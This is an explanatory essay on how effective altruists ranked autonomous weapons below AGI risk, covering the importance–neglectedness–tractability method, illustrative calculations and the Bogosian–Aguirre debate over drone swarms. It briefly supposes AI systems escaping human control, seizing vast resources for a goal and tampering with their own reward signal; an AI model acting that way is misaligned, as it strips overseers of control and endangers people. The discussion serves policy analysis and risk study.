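# How effective altruists ranked autonomous weapons against the risk from artificial general intelligence

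## What was being compared, and who was comparing it?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, then give money or choose careers accordingly. Scholars at Oxford University first formalized the idea, and *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's own website, puts its following at tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries. Effective altruists who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have had to decide which of its dangers should get money and talent first. The candidates included autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves, and the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of cognitive work. Most effective altruists who work on AI rank the risk from AGI far above autonomous weapons. The Future of Life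 Institute (FLI), a non-profit with many of the same concerns, campaigned on both.

### Autonomous weapons and AGI risk

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, uses almost the same words in its entry *Autonomous weapon*, which is listed under existential risk. The definition depends on what the weapon does, so a weapon with no AI can qualify, while even an advanced drone does not if its pilot watches a video feed and decides when to fire. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that the person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

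Weapons of this sort have existed for decades. The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries has sold since the 1990s, is a drone with a warhead in its body. Its crew launches it toward an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there until its sensor picks up a radar signal, then dives into the source without anyone approving that particular strike.

Unlike the Harpy, which hunts radars, the weapon that campaigners fear most would hunt people. It would be a small, cheap drone with a camera, software that recognises faces or other features, and an explosive charge just large enough to kill one person. Such drones are nicknamed "slaughterbots" after a short film that FLI released in 2017. A factory could make them in great numbers, and since none would need a pilot, a few people could in principle launch thousands. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that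 armed groups and criminal organisations could obtain weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. Lawful armies raise a separate worry. The laws of war require an attacker to tell civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) doubts that commanders can do this reliably with weapons whose effects they cannot predict or limit.

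AGI risk is the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, made the subject a priority in March 2015. It thought AI systems could plausibly match human performance at a wide range of cognitive tasks this century, and it saw danger in both deliberate misuse and catastrophic accidents. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* now gives two main examples: people losing control of autonomous AI systems, and dictators or others using AI to concentrate power. The autonomous systems in the first example need not be weapons, and some autonomous weapons, such as the Harpy, have nothing like general intelligence.

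Many effective altruists care about AGI chiefly because they regard it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. 80,000 Hours argues that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, even though the death tolls would be similar, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. Much of the debate among effective altruists has therefore been about whether autonomous weapons could contribute to an existential disaster.

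### How effective altruists compare problems

Cause prioritization means comparing whole problems, such as malaria or nuclear war, to decide where extra money or work does most good. The usual method compares problems by their importance (or scale), neglectedness, and tractability (or solvability). According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed this method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford, worked out a formal version in late 2014, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published its own presentation in 2016.

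The formal version breaks up the quantity a donor wants to know, the good that one more dollar does:

good per extra dollar = (good per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional rise in resources) × (proportional rise in resources per extra dollar)

The three terms on the right are scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. Suppose, as an invented example, that solving a problem completely would be worth 1,000 units of good, that the world spends $10 million a year on it, and that doubling the spending would solve 1% of it. Each 1% solved is then worth 10 units. Each 1% rise in spending solves about 0.01% of the problem, and one extra dollar raises spending by 0.00001%. Multiplying these together gives a millionth of a unit per dollar, so a whole unit costs $1 million. If the world already spent $100 million a year and nothing else changed, a unit would cost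 $10 million.

Algebraically the formula is close to trivial, since the middle quantities cancel and leave good per dollar on both sides. But it splits the answer into three quantities to estimate separately, each perhaps easier to guess than the answer itself. The neglectedness term is one divided by current spending, and it matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the rule of thumb that if two problems are similar in scale and one receives ten times the resources, progress on it will be roughly ten times harder.

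80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores instead of multiplying. A problem on which the world spends $10 million a year gets 8 points for neglectedness, and one that attracts $1 billion a year gets 4. Cutting the risk of extinction by 1% earns 14 out of 16 points for scale, the same as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. The rankings depend heavily on this equivalence, but 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and says that its measures no longer fully match its thinking. Someone who gives less weight to future generations can keep the formula, change the scale scores and get a different ranking.

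Other choices matter for weapons in particular. Narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, as malaria does against the whole of global health, so the result may depend on whether the comparison with AGI risk covers autonomous weapons alone or all military uses of AI. Another choice is whose effort to count. 80,000 Hours normally counts only people who work on a problem deliberately, and reflects everyone else's unintended help in the solvability score. Work on some problems also does little good until it is complete. A half-negotiated treaty, for example, protects few people, if any. 80,000 Hours handles such cases by expected value, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem scores the same as a certain solution to a tenth of it. That is reasonable, but someone still has to guess the probability.

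Three philosophers in the movement, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder, also proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which measures how existing work on a problem affects the value of more work. Leverage allows for early work making later work more productive, which may describe a young campaign better than steadily falling returns do.

### The organisations

Open Philanthropy is the most important funder in this history. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) explains that it now advised many donors, but outsiders still thought it was the staff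 of Good Ventures. Its mission and three criteria stayed the same. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across more than a dozen fields, including AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, researches which careers do the most good and publishes a ranking of world problems. It focused first on global poverty, then on factory farming, and then on risks that threaten future generations. By 2016 it expected AI to be the most transformative technology of its readers' lifetimes. It has much less money than Open Philanthropy, but its advice influences where people who want to do good choose to work. Founders Pledge, a charity that began in London in 2015, asks entrepreneurs to promise part of what they earn from selling their companies and employs researchers to advise them on where to give it.

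Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, works on the disarmament side. It wants a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Its *Annual Report 2025* counts over 300 member organisations working in more than 70 countries. Mines Action Canada, a member of the wider campaign against landmines, ran the coalition's finances and staffing for years. In 2025 the coalition became an independent Swiss association, and it has since widened its work to include AI systems that help soldiers choose targets.

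Most of the diplomacy takes place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted the CCW in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners want another protocol or, failing that, a separate treaty. The CCW has 128 states parties and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains.

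### Is FLI an effective-altruist organisation?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) funds research, lobbies governments and makes films for the public about the risks of powerful technologies, above all AI. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre founded it in 2014 with Meia Chita-Tegmark, Victoria Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. FLI's *Our people* page lists the same five as its board today.

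The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it "is not affiliated with the Effective Altruist movement or longtermism", the view that helping future generations is a key moral priority. FLI keeps that page current, so the denial reflects how the organisation sees itself now. It is weaker evidence about 2015, when the ties were closer.

That year Open Philanthropy gave FLI $1,186,000 to enlarge a programme of AI research grants that Elon Musk had funded. The two staffs worked together throughout the selection, and Open Philanthropy judged the result a success, but it also described poor communication on both sides and the risks of relying on an all-volunteer body. Open Philanthropy was treating FLI as an outside grantee. FLI's later language, however, stayed close to the movement's. Its *Our history* describes a $25 million grant programme launched in 2021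 against "existential risks", and in 2020 Aguirre argued on the EA Forum that people who care about such risks should care about autonomous weapons.

FLI's funding, however, came to depend much less on the movement. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made FLI a large unconditional gift, which became the endowment that pays its running costs. From then on, FLI could spend money on weapons campaigning regardless of what Open Philanthropy thought of the cause. According to FLI, its donors have no say in its decisions, except for Tallinn, who sits on the board.

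FLI also argues from a wider set of harms, naming lethal autonomous weapons alongside job losses and psychological harm to children as dangers that people face now. On balance, it seems close to effective altruism, sharing some of its people, funders and fears but rejecting the label. Its campaigning shows that people with such fears could consider the issue of autonomous weapons worth a good deal of money, but it is much weaker evidence of how effective altruists ranked these weapons.

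### Dates from 2012 to 2026

- October 2012: non-governmental organisations meeting in New York form the coalition that becomes Stop Killer Robots. It launches publicly in London in April 2013.
- May 2014: FLI holds its launch event at MIT, and CCW states hold their first meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva.
- 2015: FLI gathers AI researchers in Puerto Rico in January. Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a priority in March. In July FLI publishes an open letter against autonomous weapons.
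- December 2016: CCW states set up a formal group of governmental experts on the subject.
- November 2017: FLI releases *Slaughterbots* and screens it at the CCW.
- June 2018: FLI publishes a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.
- August 2020: FLI launches a dedicated autonomous-weapons campaign with a policy position of its own.
- 2021: Buterin endows FLI.
- March 2023: FLI calls for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. In its Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) it repeats its support for arms control on autonomous weapons.
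- December 2023: the UN General Assembly adopts its first resolution on autonomous weapons.
- 2024: FLI starts a newsletter and a database on autonomous weapons in February. In April Tallinn gives the opening keynote at a conference on the subject in Vienna.
- May 2025: 96 states attend the first UN consultations in New York devoted to autonomous weapons.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
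- December 2025: 164 states vote for a third General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.
- September 2026: FLI co-sponsors a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials call for treaty talks to begin that November.
- November 2026: the CCW's Seventh Review Conference gives its expert group two years to develop an instrument and leaves open whether it will bind anyone. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, Khaama Press reports, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, calls the outcome a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regrets a missed opportunity.

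## Why did AGI risk come out ahead?

80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy prioritized the risk from AGI early, in 2015 and 2016, and explained why at length. They wrote very little about autonomous weapons, so many of the reasons for the low ranking have to be inferred from their case for prioritizing AGI risk.

### How 80,000 Hours ranked the problems

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI first since 2016. That year it scored ten problems and, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, rated AI over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest of the ten, a gap of more than six points on its logarithmic scale. Peace appeared only as one of several potential additions to an early version of the list, according to aleph.se's *Best problems to work on*.

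In 2020 80,000 Hours published 30 further issues that it thought might deserve more attention, drawing on suggestions from six advisers. Great power conflict came first, because a war between countries such as the US, Russia and China could kill billions and because mistrust between them makes arms control harder. The list included surveillance, lie detectors, space settlement and the software that recommends posts on Facebook, but not autonomous weapons. The omission is weak evidence of how the staff ranked autonomous weapons, since they also asked readers which pressing problems they had missed. Still, they were looking for neglected dangers to the long-term future, and autonomous weapons either did not occur to them or did not seem a big enough danger.

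80,000 Hours made its next big changes in 2025. In March, Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the organisation would put its effort into AGI, because companies might plausibly build it by 2030. In June, 80,000 Hours published *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*. Its main AI profile had mostly covered systems with goals at odds with human interests, and it now added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list. It also merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict, since nuclear risks are a major part of the worst wars it could foresee.

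Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours' List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026) reproduced the ranking in January. Power-seeking AI came first, followed by extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics and a group of emerging challenges. Great power conflict was fifth, ahead of factory farming, global health and climate change. Autonomous weapons were not on the list, and they were still absent from the menu on the 80,000 Hours website in June 2026.

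80,000 Hours treats military AI as part of other problems. It has suggested making military AI systems safer as one way to work on great power conflict. It also thinks the race to AGI could start a war, for instance if Russia threatened to attack the US before the US pulled permanently ahead. Catastrophic AI misuse, which it lists as an emerging challenge, refers to the risk that malicious people could use AI to create new weapons, rather than to drones that choose their own targets.

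### What Open Philanthropy wrote about weapons

In 2015 Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave more space to catastrophic accidents than to deliberate misuse, drawing largely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that AI could quickly go from human-level intelligence to far beyond it, and that such a system might take over vast physical resources to pursue even a modest goal, such as making paperclips.

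Open Philanthropy thought an advanced AI system might eventually manage a country's whole military strategy, and that a rival who expected this might act in ways that upset nuclear deterrence. It called such risks "potentially as important" as losing control of AI and said the main organisations in the field had hardly studied them. The suggestion came from its adviser Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and now chief executive of Anthropic, who also thought the problem might be among the hardest to address. But Open Philanthropy said the strategic implications would differ from those of autonomous weapons. It grouped autonomous weapons with surveillance and unemployment as short-term problems that research on advanced AI might also help with.

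Writing about AI in general, Open Philanthropy thought it was premature to advocate regulation because people understood the risks and policy options so poorly. A funder with that view would probably have been wary of a treaty campaign, but there is no record that Open Philanthropy applied this view to weapons.

Karnofsky made the fuller argument in a 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same title as the earlier report. He focused on transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of such AI arriving within 20 years at 10% or more, and he thought both misuse and accidents could cause global catastrophes. The stakes seemed to him so much higher than those of the US policy issues Open Philanthropy had considered that they more than made up for a 90% chance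 that transformative AI would not arrive by then. He granted that advances in robotics could have "major implications for the future of warfare or policing", but wrote that most of the cause's importance lay in transformative AI and that Open Philanthropy would focus on the risks with the very highest stakes. He was interested in drones mainly as a starting point for thinking about later misuse.

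Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme, took international rivalry into account. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) distinguished misalignment risks, where an AI system does not reliably do what people want, from strategic risks, which arise from how powerful actors respond to advanced AI. So Open Philanthropy's low interest in autonomous weapons does not imply a low interest in war.

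By the winter of 2020–21, Open Philanthropy had made dozens of grants that at least partly concerned AI governance. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* again restricted the aim to transformative AI, but defined that by its effects, so a narrow system could count. Its example was the automation of parts of nuclear command in the US and Russia, which could in theory cause a nuclear war by accident. The post does not discuss autonomous weapons as a cause area. It opens with a US programme that dismantled Soviet nuclear weapons, and its only remark on arms control is a footnote saying that readers should not infer from this example that "aggressive AI arms control measures should be an urgent priority". The footnote is a disclaimer about the analogy, and it would be a stretch to call it a rejection of a treaty.

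The post does warn that a policy might do harm, which applies to treaties as much as to anything else. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so that it is worth 40 units on average. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is worth only 20, and each unit costs twice as much. Open Philanthropy said that it met this problem more often in AI governance than in some of its other areas, and that the problem was often reason enough to drop a goal.

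### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

AGI risk came out ahead mainly because it could kill more people. 80,000 Hours estimates that wars and political famines killed an average of two million people a year in the 20th century, or 200 million in all. If AGI had a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive (a figure chosen only for illustration), the expected death toll would be 400 million, twice as many, not counting people not yet born.

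Counting later generations makes the gap much wider. 80,000 Hours, using figures it calls oversimplified, assumes one generation per century for 100 million years, or a million generations. If each were as large as today's, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth as many lives as saving everyone alive now. This multiplication doesn't apply to deaths from autonomous weapons in a war from which civilisation recovers, even if a great many people die.

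Neglectedness is less clear-cut. Hardly anyone worked on AGI risk in 2015, when two of the main groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each had a budget of about $1 million. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton (2022) estimated that spending in 2020 was about $50 million and that about 300 people worked on the problem. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI*, Hilton (2023) raised the workforce estimate to 400, with a plausible range of 200 to 1,000. 80,000 Hours now estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control. These numbers are tiny compared with those for climate change or global health.

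But the campaign against autonomous weapons was small too. Stop Killer Robots has a long list of members, although a large charity can join a coalition without assigning anyone to the issue full time. No count of full-time workers on autonomous weapons seems to exist, and the number could easily have been lower than Hilton's 400. Within effective altruism, Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* called the risks of AI-enabled warfare "under-studied and under-funded". AGI risk looks more neglected by comparison if military AI is classed under great power conflict, where 80,000 Hours saw considerable existing work. The neglectedness argument therefore depends a good deal on how the problem is classified, and if autonomous weapons are considered alone, it may even favor working on them over AGI risk.

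Nobody had much evidence on tractability. It had been Karnofsky's biggest reservation about AI, since work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be futile. He changed his mind partly because researchers could already describe technical problems worth solving, such as how to ensure that a system trained on rewards doesn't tamper with its own reward signal. He also thought philanthropy was good at the slow work of building a field. 80,000 Hours guessed that doubling the effort on AI would cut the risk by 1%, which earned a modest 4 points out of 8. A treaty on autonomous weapons at least has a definite end point, though governments have to agree on it.

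### A worked comparison

How much each of these judgments matters is easier to see with numbers. All the inputs below are invented. Suppose that:

- AGI has a 5% chance of killing everyone this century. The world spends $100 million a year on reducing that risk, and doubling the spending would remove 1% of it.
- Autonomous weapons would kill 200,000 people this century who would otherwise have lived. The world spends $10 million a year on limiting them, and doubling the spending would prevent 5% of those deaths.

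The expected death toll from AGI is 400 million, so spending another $100 million on reducing the risk saves 4 million lives on average, or 40,000 per $1 million. Spending another $10 million on reducing the risk from autonomous weapons saves 10,000 lives, or 1,000 per $1 million. Money spent on AGI risk therefore saves 40 times as many lives, even though autonomous weapons are more neglected and easier to do something about in the example.

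The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. Where it counts future generations, it uses a thousand of them, each as large as today's, far fewer than the million in 80,000 Hours' illustration.

| Assumptions | AGI: lives per extra $1 million | Weapons: lives per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| As above, counting only people alive now | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of AGI catastrophe is 0.1% instead of 5% | 800 | 1,000 |
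| Chance is 5%, and future generations count | 40 million | 1,000 |
| Chance is 0.1%, and future generations count | 800,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance is 5%, future generations count, and weapons add 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction | 40 million | 4 million |
| The same, but weapons add 0.1 percentage points | 40 million | 40 million |

If only people alive now matter, the result depends on the probability of an AGI catastrophe, and autonomous weapons come out slightly ahead once it falls to about 0.1%. If future generations also count, that probability hardly matters, because AGI risk still leads by a factor of 800 at 0.1%.

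The ranking then depends on whether autonomous weapons could contribute to extinction at all, which is a question about how wars start and spread. A longtermist who wanted to dismiss autonomous weapons had to settle only this question. In this example, they need to add only a fiftieth as much extinction risk as AGI to rank equally, because each dollar spent on them does more. Someone who thinks they add no extinction risk will rate AGI thousands of times higher, while someone who puts their contribution at one in a thousand will rate the two equally, even if both people agree about neglectedness and treaties.

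### If future generations count for little, or AGI is far off

Both organizations considered that they might be wrong about AGI. Karnofsky wrote that if he thought there was a negligible chance of transformative AI within 20 years, he would still keep the subject as a focus area but give it lower priority. 80,000 Hours accepted in 2025 that AI might plateau and that other problems might then be more promising.

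Its current list covers the consequences in more detail. If readers reject its views on AGI, existential risk and future generations, and its tolerance for very uncertain work, AI stands out less, and factory farming and global health rank higher. If they also give no moral weight to animals, global health might come first. But a reader who sets aside future generations and animals and expects transformative AGI as soon as 2030 would plausibly keep AI and engineered pandemics at the top, because they threaten people alive today.

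Autonomous weapons don't gain in any of these cases, because to rise they would have to outrank malaria as well as AGI. 80,000 Hours says that GiveWell has found charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000, or about 330 lives per $1 million. In the invented example, work on autonomous weapons saves 1,000 lives per $1 million, about three times as many. If the expected deaths are 50,000 instead of 200,000, it saves only 250, fewer than the charities do. The evidence for bed nets is also much better than the evidence for any estimate of how many lives a weapons treaty would save. Someone who rejects the case for AGI because the numbers are too speculative will probably have similar doubts about the numbers for autonomous weapons.

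### Do speculative probabilities decide everything?

Critics have said that AI's high ranking depends heavily on the estimates behind it. In the 2020 essay *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, Sadoff, then a Harvard student, examined 80,000 Hours' scores for AI, which were 15 out of 16 for scale, 7 out of 10 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. The scale score relied on a chance of up to 10% that AI would cause a serious catastrophe within a century. Sadoff objected that 80,000 Hours neither cited nor explained this figure, and that a 1% reduction in the risk for twice the money was negligible. Sadoff thought the method rewarded AI for being speculative, while tuberculosis was causing certain, preventable deaths.

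The complaint about the 1% is the weaker one. Whether 1% is negligible depends on what it is 1% of, and in the example above it came to 4 million lives. 80,000 Hours had compared preparing for the risk to buying fire insurance, which people do without being sure that their house will burn down. Open Philanthropy had similarly argued that extreme uncertainty, combined with plausibility and very large stakes, favours preparing. It had also looked for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for, approached senior computer scientists, and found most of what it heard unconvincing.

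This seems a good answer to anyone who would ignore a risk just because nobody can measure it. As 80,000 Hours points out, people who refuse to guess still choose among problems, but without thinking much about it. The argument does little, however, to explain why the figure should be 10% rather than 1% or 0.1%. Karnofsky admitted that his views might come from an "echo chamber" of close advisers and fellow effective altruists. In *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), he described philanthropy of this kind as driven by a large number of judgment calls. According to 80,000 Hours, the median estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus of the time left until AGI has since fallen, from 50 years in 2020 to five. That supports Karnofsky's decision to take a 20-year horizon seriously, but the chance of catastrophe once AGI exists remains about as debatable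 as before.

The insurance argument also supports taking the risk from autonomous weapons seriously. Anyone who accepts a rough guess about AGI risk cannot reject a scenario in which autonomous weapons lead to nuclear war merely because its probability is also a guess. They would have to explain why that probability should be much lower.

### What was argued, and what nobody wrote down

Aguirre, the FLI co-founder who made the case for autonomous weapons as a cause on the EA Forum in 2020, said then that he had never seen the sceptical case made in detail in writing. His remark is evidence only of what had reached him, and he was campaigning for that cause, but it fits the published record of the big organisations well. Open Philanthropy's documents of 2015 and 2016 give autonomous weapons and military robotics a few sentences. The reasons in them (short-term, lower stakes) are legitimate,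 but nobody there seems to have worked them through for weapons, with estimates of deaths or of the chance of escalation.

On 16 December 2025 the EA Forum page for autonomous weapons listed seven posts. Two were by a contributor called kbog, "Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons" and the 36-minute "On AI Weapons", and both are older than Aguirre's. So at least one effective altruist had published sceptical views, but as an individual and not for a funder.

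The rest of the page shows how little discussion there was. Aguirre's post had a score of 101 (roughly, votes for minus votes against), and kbog's two posts had 69 and 17. A general review of organisations that work on the long-term future had the highest score, 191. The newest of the seven posts were about three years old. Users label posts by hand, so the page probably misses some. A low count also doesn't show whether people had considered the subject and dismissed it or had never thought about it.

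In June 2026, 80,000 Hours' *World problems* archive held 21 items on factory farming and 17 on great power conflict, but had no heading for autonomous weapons.

Effective altruists argued publicly and in detail for putting AGI first. They ranked autonomous weapons low mostly by implication, combining a general rule that only the highest stakes deserve priority with an assumption that the stakes of these weapons are not that high. Open Philanthropy stated the rule openly. The assumption may well be right, but before 2020 only individuals on a forum seem to have defended it at any length.

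## How much harm could autonomous weapons do?

The fullest public debate on this among effective altruists seems to be between Kyle Bogosian, who posted on the EA Forum as "kbog", and Anthony Aguirre of FLI. Bogosian argued in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017) that effective altruists should not campaign against autonomous weapons, and he made the case again in a much longer post in 2019. Aguirre, who had read neither post, argued the opposite in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). Bogosian answered him point by point in the comments, and Aguirre replied.

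Neither man was neutral. Aguirre was campaigning for a treaty. Bogosian had served in a field artillery unit, and in 2017 he disclosed that he was starting work on a research proposal for the US Army Research Office, though he said he had formed his opinions earlier.

### Could a few people kill a hundred thousand?

Aguirre classed small drones that hunt people as weapons of mass destruction, by which he meant weapons that let one person kill many with very little support. Guns and tanks don't qualify, because the deaths they cause rise roughly in line with the number of people fighting. He worried less about autonomous weapons that attack crewed vehicles and bases, since their targets are more likely to be military.

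He supposed that a factory could soon make such drones for $100 each. If half of them killed someone, each death would take two drones, or $200, which he doubled to allow for delivery. At $400 a death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. He thought the drones might fit into one 40-foot shipping container, which is barely possible, since each of the 200,000 drones would have roughly the space of a drinks can. He compared this with a 100-kiloton nuclear bomb on downtown San Francisco, which would kill an estimated 200,000 people but would first require a state to spend billions on development.

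Aguirre also thought people would be more willing to use the drones than a nuclear bomb. The drones would leave buildings standing, and an attacker could program them to spare children or to target only one ethnic group. He expected this selectivity to ease people's qualms about mass murder.

The $400 figure depends heavily on guesses. If one drone in ten worked instead of one in two, each death would cost $2,000. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates that Russia's Shahed drones hit their targets less than 10% of the time. The Shahed is a very different weapon that costs about $35,000, can fly 2,000 km and often faces air defences, so its record shows only that a success rate of one in two can't be taken for granted.

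Bogosian focused on how the drones would reach so many people rather than on their price. In a comment on Aguirre's post, he wrote that a $100 drone has a range of around 100 metres, and that the consumer models that fly up to 8 km cost from several hundred to several thousand dollars. At 20 km/h, a swarm would need half an hour to spread 10 km from its container. The first explosions would alert people nearby, who would warn others by phone. Most people are indoors or in vehicles at any given time, and the rest would only have to take shelter until the batteries ran out. An attacker who used several containers would have to coordinate them, perhaps while defenders jammed the signals.

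He also thought that producing hundreds of thousands of killer drones was too big an industrial task for a terrorist group, and that no army would build drones for mass murder and then lose them to terrorists. Three years after FLI's film, nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, which suggested to him that they were not so easy to make or so useful.

Aguirre replied that this was highly speculative and assumed that attackers would improve little while defenders protected every crowded place. He cited Turkey's Kargu drone as a sign that such weapons were fairly easy to develop. He agreed that small states were a far greater danger than terrorist groups, but said that manufacturers sell weapons abroad and that states pass them on, as Syria had done with Hezbollah. Bogosian answered that anyone who imagines better attacks should also imagine better defences.

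Bogosian's objections are strong if the attacker is a terrorist group that opens one container on one afternoon. They are weaker if the attacker is a state, which could bring many containers and attack again the next day. The objections suggest that $40 million is much too low, but they don't rule out an attack on that scale.

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) then asked, in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, whether swarms could cause a global catastrophe. They set the threshold at one million deaths across several regions, over a period of minutes to several years. At Aguirre's success rate, killing that many people would take two million drones.

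They doubted that a state with other options would use drones for mass killing. A Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million. If each warhead killed 200,000 people, the number in Aguirre's San Francisco example, the cost would be about $80 a death, a fifth of his figure for drones. Neither figure includes development costs. Drones would mainly appeal to states that cannot get nuclear material.

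Maas and colleagues also doubted that factories could make enough drones for an attack on this scale. In 2019 the defence information company Janes expected the world to buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. But shops sold around five million consumer drones in 2020, so such an attack could become possible if the whole commercial industry switched to weapons. The three concluded that swarms might one day cause mass casualties in cities but were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future. They were less sure about drones that carried chemical or biological agents, which hardly anyone had studied.

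Later events have undercut the argument about production. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, claims that they hit more than 176,500 targets in the first five months of 2026, according to Charter 97's *How Much Does It Cost Ukraine To Eliminate A Single Russian Occupier?* (2026). Janes was probably counting larger and more expensive aircraft, but Ukraine has evidently obtained very large numbers of small armed drones while at war.

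### Would robots make war more common?

Many campaigners fear that governments will go to war more readily once they risk no soldiers, and that more civilians will die as a result. Bogosian replied in 2017 that governments also mind losing expensive machines. If they minded this as much as losing equally capable soldiers, he argued, robots would not make war more attractive. But he accepted that governments probably care more about losing soldiers.

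He had modelled this in an undergraduate paper, assuming that half of the people killed in wars are civilians. In the model, replacing soldiers with robots raised total casualties only if it cut what governments saw as the total cost of war by more than a third. Suppose a government values everything it would lose in a war, including its soldiers, at $90 billion. If using machines cut that loss by $40 billion, wars would become so much more common that the extra civilian deaths would outnumber the soldiers saved. If it cut the loss by only $20 billion, fewer people would die overall.

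In 2019 Bogosian put the point more simply. If a typical war kills as many civilians as soldiers, and automation saves all the soldiers, the number of wars would have to more than double before total deaths rose. If three quarters of the dead are civilians, an increase of just over a third would be enough, though Bogosian thought even that was unlikely. Together, his two results seem to depend on the assumption that wars become about twice as common when their cost to governments falls by a third, and there is little evidence for or against that.

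The arithmetic also holds only if both sides automate. By Bogosian's figures, the Iraq War killed about 4,800 coalition soldiers, 35,000 Iraqi combatants and 100,000 civilians. Replacing only the coalition's soldiers with robots would have saved 3% of those lives, and a 4% increase in the number of such wars would have cancelled the gain. He conceded in 2017 that robots might do more harm in foreign interventions than in wars of national defence. By 2019 he was arguing that many interventions do good, so making them easier could just as well be a benefit. Readers will disagree about the value of intervention whatever they think of robots.

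His best point was that a government that gave up autonomous weapons could still fight wars with few casualties of its own by using remotely controlled vehicles. Aguirre partly agreed, writing in a footnote that small drones with human pilots should offer the US most of the same advantages, except where an enemy can block the signal.

Aguirre himself expected more conflict because victims would struggle to prove who had sent an autonomous weapon, and because using one would cost little money and risk no lives on the attacker's side. He thought the American drone programme showed how much the lower risk mattered, at least for violence short of war. Bogosian saw a contradiction in claiming both that leaders would regard these weapons as risk-free and that the weapons would lead to dangerous escalation. Bogosian also argued that victims would be less likely to strike back at once if they didn't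 know who had attacked them. But both claims could be true if most attacks have no consequences and a few go very wrong, or if leaders misjudge the danger.

### Would a clash get out of hand?

Bogosian expected armies to adopt machines only once the machines made no more mistakes than soldiers. He also thought a clash between machines would cause less anger, because a government can accept money for a lost drone but not for a dead crew. A commenter compared the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms sent the US stock market down about 10% within minutes before it recovered. The commenter said a military equivalent could kill 100 million people before anyone stopped it. Bogosian answered that this would require machines to command whole theatres of war. By 2019 he had shifted a little, and thought autonomous weapons would probably make escalation worse on balance, though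 lower anger over lost machines would offset some of the danger.

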